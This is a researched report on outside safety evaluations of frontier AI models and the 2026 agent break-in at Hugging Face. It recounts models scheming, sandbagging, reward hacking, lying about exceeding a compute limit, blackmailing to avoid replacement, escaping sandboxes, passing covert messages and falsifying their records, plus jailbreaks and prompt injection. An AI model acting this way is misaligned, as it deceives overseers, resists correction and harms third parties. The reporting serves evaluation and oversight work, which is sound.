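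In another test, the model read in its files either that its developers were still evaluating it or that they had approved it for release and stopped watching. o1 pursued the developers' goal during evaluation and its original goal after approval in 38% of cases, and Gemini 1.5 did so in 42%. Apollo also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by letting models discover that scoring above 50% on a maths test would lead the developers to remove their mathematical skills. Three models, including o1, did significantly worse than when they had a reason to score well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. This is a concern for tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score might not mean the model lacks the ability.

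According to TIME, o1 was the only model that schemed at least once in every scenario. It also had the lowest confession rate when questioned, about 20%, compared with more than 80% for Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus.

The nudge made a big difference. Without it, o1 tried to switch off its monitoring in 0.3% of runs, probably just one run, since Apollo ran that test about 300 times. The invented scores are harder to dismiss, because o1 made them up 5% of the time with no nudge.

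### What a contrived scenario can establish

The scenarios can be criticised as contrived. Few customers tell a model that nothing matters except its goal and then give it access to evidence that they intend to thwart that goal. A model that deceives people after such an instruction is, in a sense, doing as it was told. *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways* also warns against concluding that a model "intends" to deceive, and instead treats the behaviour as an engineering fault.

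Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told TIME that results like these are fairly fragile and can shift with small changes in the prompt. In his experience, they are often wrong by 50% but not usually by 90%. By that estimate, o1's 13% in the replacement test might really be 6% or 7%, but probably not 1%.

Apollo concedes much of this. Its director, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that Apollo did not claim the scenarios were realistic, or that models could cause a catastrophe with their current abilities. The study tested whether models could scheme, rather than how likely they were to do it. Hobbhahn told Wiblin in an interview that the ability matters because a sufficiently capable system whose goals differ from its developers' could pretend to share theirs until it had achieved its own goals.

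A reader can accept both positions, because a single clear run shows that a model can do something, however artificial the setting, but gives little evidence of how often customers would encounter the behaviour. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves, because Apollo ran the same tests on all six. Even the comparisons depend on models behaving the same way when they suspect a test, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that such suspicions have affected results.

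### Who could read o1's reasoning

Before answering, o1 writes a chain of thought that OpenAI hides from users. TIME does not report how long Apollo had with the model or whether Apollo could see more of this reasoning than customers could. OpenAI's staff could read the reasoning. They checked it and o1's answers for deception and put the rate at 0.17%, counting things such as made-up book references and nonexistent policies that the model treated as binding. Apollo measured something different, so this low figure does not contradict Apollo's higher ones.

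Access to the reasoning matters because a mistake and a deliberate act can look the same. For several of the other models, Apollo found passages where the model wrote out its plan to mislead. But reading the reasoning is not always enough, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet still underperformed on purpose when Apollo suppressed its chain of thought.

By November 2025, OpenAI had given several outside organisations direct access to chains of thought. It had also reviewed Apollo's report on o1 for confidentiality and accuracy before Apollo published it. The report gave OpenAI little reason to delay the launch, because Apollo judged that o1 was not good enough at acting on its own to cause catastrophic harm.

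### o3 cheats at its tasks

The joint system card for o3 and o4-mini, two newer reasoning models, is dated 16 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). METR published its own results the same day. It had tested earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI had shared some internal test results to help it interpret its findings. METR estimated that, with 50% reliability, o3 could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and o4-mini could complete tasks that take an hour and a quarter. Both models did better than any public model, and better than METR had projected from past trends.

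METR also found that o3 cheated in about 1% of all attempts. The model tried to get a high score by exploiting the scoring system or the task's set-up instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. On a task that involved speeding up a computation, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR scored successful cheats as zero, so they did not inflate its estimate.

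METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) shows that the 1% average hides large differences between sets of tasks. On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, or in roughly 30% of runs. On one of those tasks it cheated every time. METR thought the gap might arise because the RE-Bench tasks let the model see exactly how it would be scored, though those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software.

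These results are less open to the complaint about contrived scenarios than Apollo's. METR had not given o3 a conflicting goal or told it that nothing else mattered. It had tried the tasks on people beforehand, to make sure the instructions were clear. Those people could earn money for a high score, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. (They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.)

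o3 did not always misunderstand what people wanted. After o3 planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was fine. On the task where METR told it not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference. When METR presented the same task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. METR cautioned that o3 could probably tell the scientists were made up, and that a model may treat a test as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome.

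The true rates of cheating may be higher. METR searched for it by examining suspiciously high scores and by having another AI model read the runs. When METR used both methods on runs by the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found five cases, only two of which showed up with both methods.

METR got a limited look at o3's reasoning. It built a classifier to spot reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then sent METR the 15 chains of thought that the classifier had marked most suspicious and ten others chosen at random. In these 25, the model's private reasoning matched what it had openly described in its answers. METR thought the arrangement was promising because outsiders could check a model's reasoning without the company handing all of it over. However, METR still depended on OpenAI to run the search and pass on the results.

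METR found similar cheating in the released version of o3, so any changes OpenAI made between the checkpoint and the launch had not removed it. METR did not think o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and it considered the cheating fairly harmless for now because it was easy to notice. It worried more that if a company penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat less visibly. METR suggested fixing the faults in the scoring instead.

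### Apollo's results on o3 and o4-mini

Apollo tested the same two models for scheming, again nudging them strongly towards a goal. They scored lower than o1, but both deceived people at times. In one test, a model had 100 credits of computing power for an urgent job and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator asked about this, it said it had stayed within the original budget. In another test, o3 promised, in return for extra access, not to use a particular tool, then used it.

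Apollo also measured how well o3 could sabotage another AI system when explicitly told to. The result is therefore evidence of ability rather than inclination, as OpenAI noted when it published the findings. Apollo thought either model was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by scheming, but expected smaller harms if nobody monitored them, such as a model hiding a mistake that leaves a user with faulty code.

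### Days where there had been months

A few days before o3 came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, described a cut from months to days. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, OpenAI's safety staff and outside groups had recently received "just days" to evaluate its latest models, while GPT-4's testers had up to six months. One person said that tests of GPT-4 had turned up dangerous abilities only after two months. Another, who knew about the testing of o3, called the new pace "reckless" and blamed demand for the model.

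The newspaper also reported, according to The Decoder, that a former technical employee of OpenAI called it bad practice to test checkpoints and then release a different version. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

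METR tested o3 and o4-mini for 15 days, according to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* gives the period as three weeks, which would match if OpenAI counted only working days. METR described its time with o3 as relatively short, though earlier in the year it had received a checkpoint of another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, only a week before release. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had connected the model only to simple supporting software and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

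The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat overstates the change. Most of that model's testers spent no more than a working week on it, spread over several months. A specialist team with ready-made tests can do more in two weeks than many of those testers did in half a year. Automation also helps, but only with tests that somebody has already devised. A two-week test would still miss a danger that takes two months to find, and a company that learns of a problem a day or two before launch has little time to fix it.

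OpenAI's answer about checkpoints was correct for METR's main finding, since the released o3 cheated much as the earlier version had. OpenAI also reported giving outside assessors the final launch candidates, though METR's published evaluation tested earlier checkpoints.

METR concluded from the exercise that testing a model's abilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself." It wanted evaluators to test models during development as well, and to check whether the models were deliberately underperforming.

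Other companies besides OpenAI also set short deadlines, and the practice continued. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators still typically got days rather than weeks. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer access lets evaluators design tests for the specific model and rerun those that go wrong, but it takes up the company's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule.

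### Claude Opus 4: advice against deployment

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to look for sabotage and deception in an early checkpoint, in order to catch problems its own testing might miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) includes Apollo's summary.

The checkpoint deceived people strategically more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It tried to subvert its developers more actively than earlier models did, and sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some runs it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading malware. Apollo thought none of these attempts would have worked in practice. The checkpoint was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems, and Apollo did not believe it could cause a catastrophe.

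Apollo nevertheless advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally", because it schemed at such high rates in situations where deception was useful. Apollo based this advice on its finding that the checkpoint was more inclined to scheme than any predecessor. Evaluators therefore can't fully rely here on their usual defence, that they measure what a model can do and not how often it will do it.

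Anthropic raised familiar objections to Apollo's method. Most of the tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Some featured obviously invented companies, such as "SocialMedia Co." Anthropic therefore considered the absolute level of risk uncertain. But it had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests, and it called the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". This reading seems right, because artificial prompts alone cannot explain why one Claude model behaves so much worse than the last.

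### The missing training data

Anthropic traced most of the problems to the checkpoint's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user's request. When told to by a system prompt, early versions of Claude Opus 4 would order illegal drugs in a simulated market, look for weapons-grade nuclear material or advise on terrorist attacks. A model that obeyed such prompts would also tend to take the phrase "at any cost" literally.

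While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples, the only set in that stage of training that included harmful system prompts. It restored the examples, but it did not think the omission was the whole cause, and it needed several other changes to the training to control the problem. Afterwards the model very rarely obeyed such prompts. In a test where the system prompt told it to sell sham medical products, early versions complied almost every time, while the final version complied far less often, at the level of previous Claude models.

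The repair was substantial, but it is impossible to say how much Apollo contributed to it. Anthropic's staff had already noticed similar behaviour, and the system card does not credit Apollo with discovering the missing data. Apollo's report probably added urgency because it put an outside group's objection in writing.

### Advice on a checkpoint, not a veto on a product

Fortune (2025) reported within days of the launch that Apollo had advised against deploying an early version of the model. Anthropic changed the model considerably before releasing it. Apollo did not test the final version and took no position on its release.

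The advice also covered use inside the company. Anthropic's assessment drew on "actual internal and external pilot usage," so some people used versions of the model before launch. If any of them used the checkpoint that Apollo tested, Anthropic did not follow that part of the advice.

Apollo could not have blocked the release. Under Anthropic's rules, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, decided which protections the model needed. They released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any earlier Claude model because they could not rule out that it would help someone build a biological or similar weapon, not because of Apollo's findings on deception.

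Apollo did not test the model again, and Anthropic had no results for the final version on Apollo's tests, so the public has only Anthropic's word that the behaviour improved. Anthropic believed, mainly from an automated audit using similar scenarios, that the model's behaviour was now roughly in line with that of others already on the market. One of Anthropic's own experiments makes this a little harder to accept. The final model, playing an assistant at a fictional company, read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Even when the emails described its replacement as sharing its values, it threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left it no other way to avoid being replaced, but earlier Claude models blackmailed the engineer less often in the same position.

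In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive such a warning and not bring it back for the final model. The commenter still praised the system card overall, and thought companies that neither admitted such risks nor tried to reduce them were far worse. Both points are fair. Anthropic published a damaging verdict it could have withheld, but Apollo already had the tests, and rerunning them on the final model would have been the most direct way to find out whether the fixes had worked.

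## Testing the safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 2025

In the summer of 2025, outside testers repeatedly tested the safeguards OpenAI had built to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. OpenAI used these safeguards in ChatGPT agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI repaired them, and UK AISI attacked them again, whereas Apollo tested Claude Opus 4 only once.

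### A different question

ChatGPT agent can research a subject online, operate websites and run code for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But earlier models had come close to that threshold and each new one was slightly more capable, so OpenAI treated the agent as having crossed it. The company's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk.

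Seven outside experts in biosafety and biosecurity still assessed what the model knew, each spending three to five hours with a helpful-only version. They thought it could save someone with laboratory experience days of research, though it also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months. But OpenAI was already assuming that the model might be dangerous, so it was more pressing to find out whether the safeguards would hold. Safeguards are easier to test in one respect, because testers only have to show that they obtained forbidden information, not that anyone could build a weapon with it.

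OpenAI expected that an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months. A single harmful answer would therefore matter much less than a universal jailbreak, which could produce many.

OpenAI used several layers of defence. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether the content was safe to show. Automated systems and staff also looked for abusive accounts to ban. On difficult prompts from red teamers, the trained model alone gave a safe answer 88% of the time. On a separate set of hard cases, the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content. If the model's training and the monitor failed independently, only about 2% of attempts would get past both, but attackers look for methods that defeat both at once, so the failures may not be independent.

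### Sixteen specialists, 179 reports

OpenAI recruited 16 members of its Red Teaming Network, all with PhDs relevant to biosafety and experience in earlier biosafety campaigns. They used a version of the agent's web interface that had the trained refusals and early versions of the filters. OpenAI asked them to extract as much as they could of the information on a list that reflected possible routes to a weapon.

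The testers filed 179 reports and judged the model's behaviour unsafe in 110 of them. The other 69 described conversations they thought were safe but wanted OpenAI to look at, including 25 in which the model seemed too cautious about harmless biology. Sixteen reports exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either fixed the problem in each of these 16 or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It did not publish how many fell into each group, so the number of real faults could be well below 16.

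OpenAI also used the campaign to test its process for banning users. It ran two days of the testers' traffic through its enforcement system, which queued every active tester for human review, and staff then banned their accounts. Tests before a launch seldom cover enforcement. However, testers who repeatedly request weapons information are probably easier to detect than a patient attacker who mixes such requests with ordinary ones.

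FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent over two weeks. It found three weaknesses, each of which let it bypass some layers of the safeguards but not all. FAR.AI warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, so a failure in that monitoring could undermine the other layers. It still found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly.

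A separate campaign tested the agent with novices, supplied by a contractor, who had trained in science or engineering but not biology. They took one quiz with only a search engine and another with both a search engine and the agent. The questions were about producing either anthrax or the plant poison abrin. Average scores on abrin were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and on anthrax they were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and found none. The study could have missed a modest benefit, and a written quiz is a poor substitute for laboratory work.

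### Seven universal jailbreaks

The US and British institutes tested the safeguards under their voluntary agreements with OpenAI. UK AISI began in May by testing an earlier version of the safeguards on o3. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute received prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. Its testers could also read the monitor's chain of thought. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately, and it suspended account bans. UK AISI confirms in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it received non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

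This was far more access than the institutes had for o1, and more than any real attacker would have. It let UK AISI find faults faster, but some of those faults would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

Over four rounds of testing and repair, UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* calls this the first case its author knew of a government body directly making a model safer. The claim is plausible, because the 2024 tests had no known effect.

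The institute continued its work through the launch of GPT-5, with meetings about once a week, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. These led the company to change the product, change how it enforced its policies, or retrain the classifiers. Several of the faults were in the product's configuration rather than the model's judgement. They let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system, and testers could find them only by examining the whole product.

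UK AISI concluded that the defences had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the work, its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. An ordinary user attempting the same would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

### What remained open at launch

When ChatGPT agent launched, outside testers had not confirmed all seven patches. OpenAI wrote in the system card published that day that it would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing, so at least part of the retest came after the launch.

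OpenAI also accepted that someone might find a new universal jailbreak. It considered the risk low enough because finding one would be difficult, it could ban people who tried, and it had a team ready to fix problems quickly. On launch day, it invited outsiders to look for one in a prize contest, the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025).

The safeguards also had smaller gaps. Forbidden information could appear briefly in the running display of the agent's work, even when the monitor blocked the final answer. A user might also collect details piece by piece over many sessions. OpenAI thought the displayed fragments would rarely be detailed enough to cause harm, and cited the novices' quiz scores as evidence that piecemeal questioning would achieve little.

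Prompt injection was the other main subject of the human red teaming. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. Several cybersecurity organisations tested for this, but OpenAI did not name them or publish what they found. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the agent resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch private data and give it away, compared with 75% for the version of Operator based on o3. These figures cover the model alone. OpenAI also added filters, restricted the agent's network access and disabled ChatGPT's memory, evidently to manage a known weakness in the model.

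### Two security flaws, repaired in a day

OpenAI reports that CAISI identified two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent during "ongoing probing". CAISI had early access to the system, which helped its team learn how it worked, and later tested the released product. OpenAI does not say when CAISI found the flaws, but the order of its account suggests that it was after the launch on 17 July.

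Flaws in ChatGPT agent could, under certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then used ChatGPT agent to help develop an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

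The repair was impressively fast, but customers had probably been using a vulnerable product until then. The case also shows the value of letting testers continue after a launch, since CAISI needed time to discover that two seemingly harmless flaws were serious.

### GPT-5: 400 testers and two totals

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quotes the company's figures of more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. That total is at least four times the highest estimate for GPT-4's 50 testers, based on the range of hours per tester that Murgia reported, but the average of about 22 hours each falls within that range. The priorities were violent attack planning, jailbreaks, prompt injections and biological weapons.

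SC Media, citing an OpenAI spokesperson, reports a lower total of about 5,000 hours for internal and external red teaming. The most likely explanation is that the spokesperson was describing only part of the work. In September, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours for three campaigns testing its biological safeguards.

Other outside groups examined GPT-5's abilities rather than its safeguards. OpenAI arranged assessments of deception, laboratory planning, hacking and long tasks done without human help. METR and the security company Irregular published reports on the model. Biology experts ran their own scenarios from start to finish on a helpful-only version and judged how much it would help a novice compared with an expert.

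FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) describes the most serious safeguard failure that any private tester has reported from the campaign. FAR.AI thought GPT-5 was better protected than o3 against misuse for weapons of mass destruction, but its testers still got past every real-time safeguard. OpenAI addressed the vulnerability before launch, and the two organisations were still discussing further improvements that autumn. FAR.AI had defeated only some of the layers of safeguards on ChatGPT agent.

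FAR.AI had also told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that their public models would try to talk people into harmful beliefs, such as support for extremism, when a user asked them to. GPT-5 and newer versions of the other companies' models complied much less often, and in some cases the rate fell by more than 50 percentage points.

Within days of GPT-5's release, at least three groups said they had jailbroken it, according to SC Media. SPLX, a company that sells red teaming, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on the default version and scored it 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety. SPLX co-founder Ante Gojsalic told CyberScoop that the result was "terrible". Microsoft's red team had rated GPT-5 among the safest OpenAI models.

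These verdicts conflict less than they appear to. SPLX's assessment covered risks to businesses, such as leaked data, and the scores improved significantly when it gave the model better instructions. SPLX also has a commercial interest in finding faults. But OpenAI had put much of its testing effort into biology, and a monitor that blocks weapons information does not stop a chatbot from leaking a company's data.

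### What the institutes found at Anthropic

Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* on 12 September 2025, the same day OpenAI published an account of its own work with the two institutes. Anthropic's post concerns its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and continued testing afterwards.

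Anthropic gave the testers models with protections ranging from none to the full set. The testers also had documents describing the safeguards and known weaknesses, and could see how the classifiers scored each attempt. At critical stages, the teams were in contact every day.

The testers found several universal jailbreaks and other ways past the filters. Anthropic patched some individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a more basic weakness, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of attacks. It was still using another recent jailbreak to improve its defences when it published the account.

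Anthropic gave no total and did not date its findings, so readers can't tell which repairs preceded the launch of Claude Opus 4. Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that UK AISI's biosecurity work with both companies found dozens of vulnerabilities. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts for details of the improvements. The institutes have therefore endorsed the general account, but most of the evidence about particular repairs comes from the companies.

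### Why the repairs are visible, and what they prove

Safeguard tests leave a clearer record of what was found and fixed than most red teaming does, because a jailbreak is a specific fault that the developer can reproduce. The developer can change a filter, often without retraining the model, and repeat the attack to see whether it still works. Findings of bias or deception are harder to follow because people may disagree about what counts as a failure, and a change in training can affect much else. Companies also have an incentive to publicise faults they have already fixed, which may make the record look more complete than it is.

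*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that after OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities its testers had found, it was unclear how hard it would be to find more. Even seven repairs don't show how many jailbreaks remain, because nobody knows how many weaknesses there were to begin with.

The effort needed to find the next jailbreak is more informative. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first system's biological safeguards in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to take far longer.

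By then UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The same model could also be much easier to jailbreak for harmful requests outside biology. Seven hours is a large improvement on ten minutes, but it is still only one working day for an expert.

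## Evaluators working inside the companies, 2026

Before 2026, outside testers usually had days or weeks to examine a model shortly before its release. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic let some of them work inside the companies as embedded evaluators, with access to some internal records and staff. The change owed much to a break-in by AI agents at OpenAI, mainly involving a model that the company never meant to release.

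### Launch tests and a wider review

Testing before launches continued. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 9 July 2026. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo tested that model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo compared it with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints. That looks like an improvement on its test of Claude Opus 4, which covered a single checkpoint.

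METR had already assessed companies instead of individual models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public one. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of product launches.

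### The break-in at Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models by rewarding them for completing tasks. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, many of which had no internet access and no permitted way for agents to contact one another. On 12 May an agent left a note for others in a store of software packages that the sandboxes shared. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not realise that agents were using the store as a message board. The security team rebuilt the store, which happened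 to wipe the messages, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

One of those tests, ExploitGym, asks agents to break into a piece of software and retrieve a flag, as in the government institutes' hacking challenges. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. Agents that were stuck started a new message board on 8 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attackers ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data.

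The attack could not have raised the agents' scores. They had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they had found them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

METR had thought o3's cheating fairly harmless because it was easy to notice. This time, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring produced an alert. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

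An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol drove the attack, running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate how the agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first so it could answer questions about its data, and then so it could give them a fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps in the first set.

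By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, compared with METR's 25 chains of thought from o3. However, the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The OpenAI agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale.

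OpenAI limited the investigation to the attack on Hugging Face and the days leading up to it, excluding the earlier incidents in training and the company's response. The investigators therefore did not examine why a team's observations in May did not prevent the attack in July, which is arguably what outsiders most need to know to judge whether OpenAI can prevent another.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

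METR worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It admitted that this concern had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

### Why a test before release would have missed it

In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks of losing control of a model may come while the company is using it internally, often long before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot examine by questioning the model.

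Apollo's other reason for wanting outside evaluators to have deeper access is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* explains that a model able to both deceive people and recognise a test could appear harmless during the test and act differently afterwards.

Apollo is right about the incident and could have added that a pre-release test would never have taken place, because OpenAI had no plan to release the research model.

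An embedded evaluator would at least have had a chance of catching the problem, but it is less certain that one would have caught it. OpenAI's own staff saw signs of it in May, and the company took until July to understand them. An evaluator would have needed to see the right logs at the right time or talk to the team that had noticed the signs. Apollo also has an interest in the answer, since it was offering to do the work.

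### The September promises

By then, the companies' leaders had promised something close to what Apollo wanted. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as the first step in that proposal. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

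Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee-like access" to internal company systems. The White House accord, which included a commitment to independent audits, followed on 29 September.

These commitments differ because a company could hire an outside auditor, as the accord requires, but give that auditor far less access than an employee has. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on OpenAI's November agreements, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He takes this as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from that stronger commitment, though he hopes the pilot will lead to it.

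Apollo welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. It proposed that developers state specific safety claims and let evaluators try to verify or disprove them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They published an open letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) connects the dismissals with the investigation of the Hugging Face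 attack.

Chan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

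OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no specifics. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers feared OpenAI might go back on a recent safety commitment, and that the company denied it.

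People outside OpenAI cannot judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. The link with METR comes from Korbak's account of his own case, which does not show that OpenAI accused all three researchers of leaking to METR.

The dismissals could affect embedded evaluators either way. The letter described former colleagues as afraid to speak in ways that had been integral to the job. These evaluators learn a lot from such conversations, and staff may say less after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs. Nathan Labenz lost his place among GPT-4's outside testers in a similar dispute over confidentiality, but as a volunteer he had much less to lose than an employee.

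### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR started work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Altman's promise, and finished on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff time at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

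The evaluators were trying to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new AI. If models take over more of that work, each generation may help produce the next one faster, and people may have less time to notice problems.

METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

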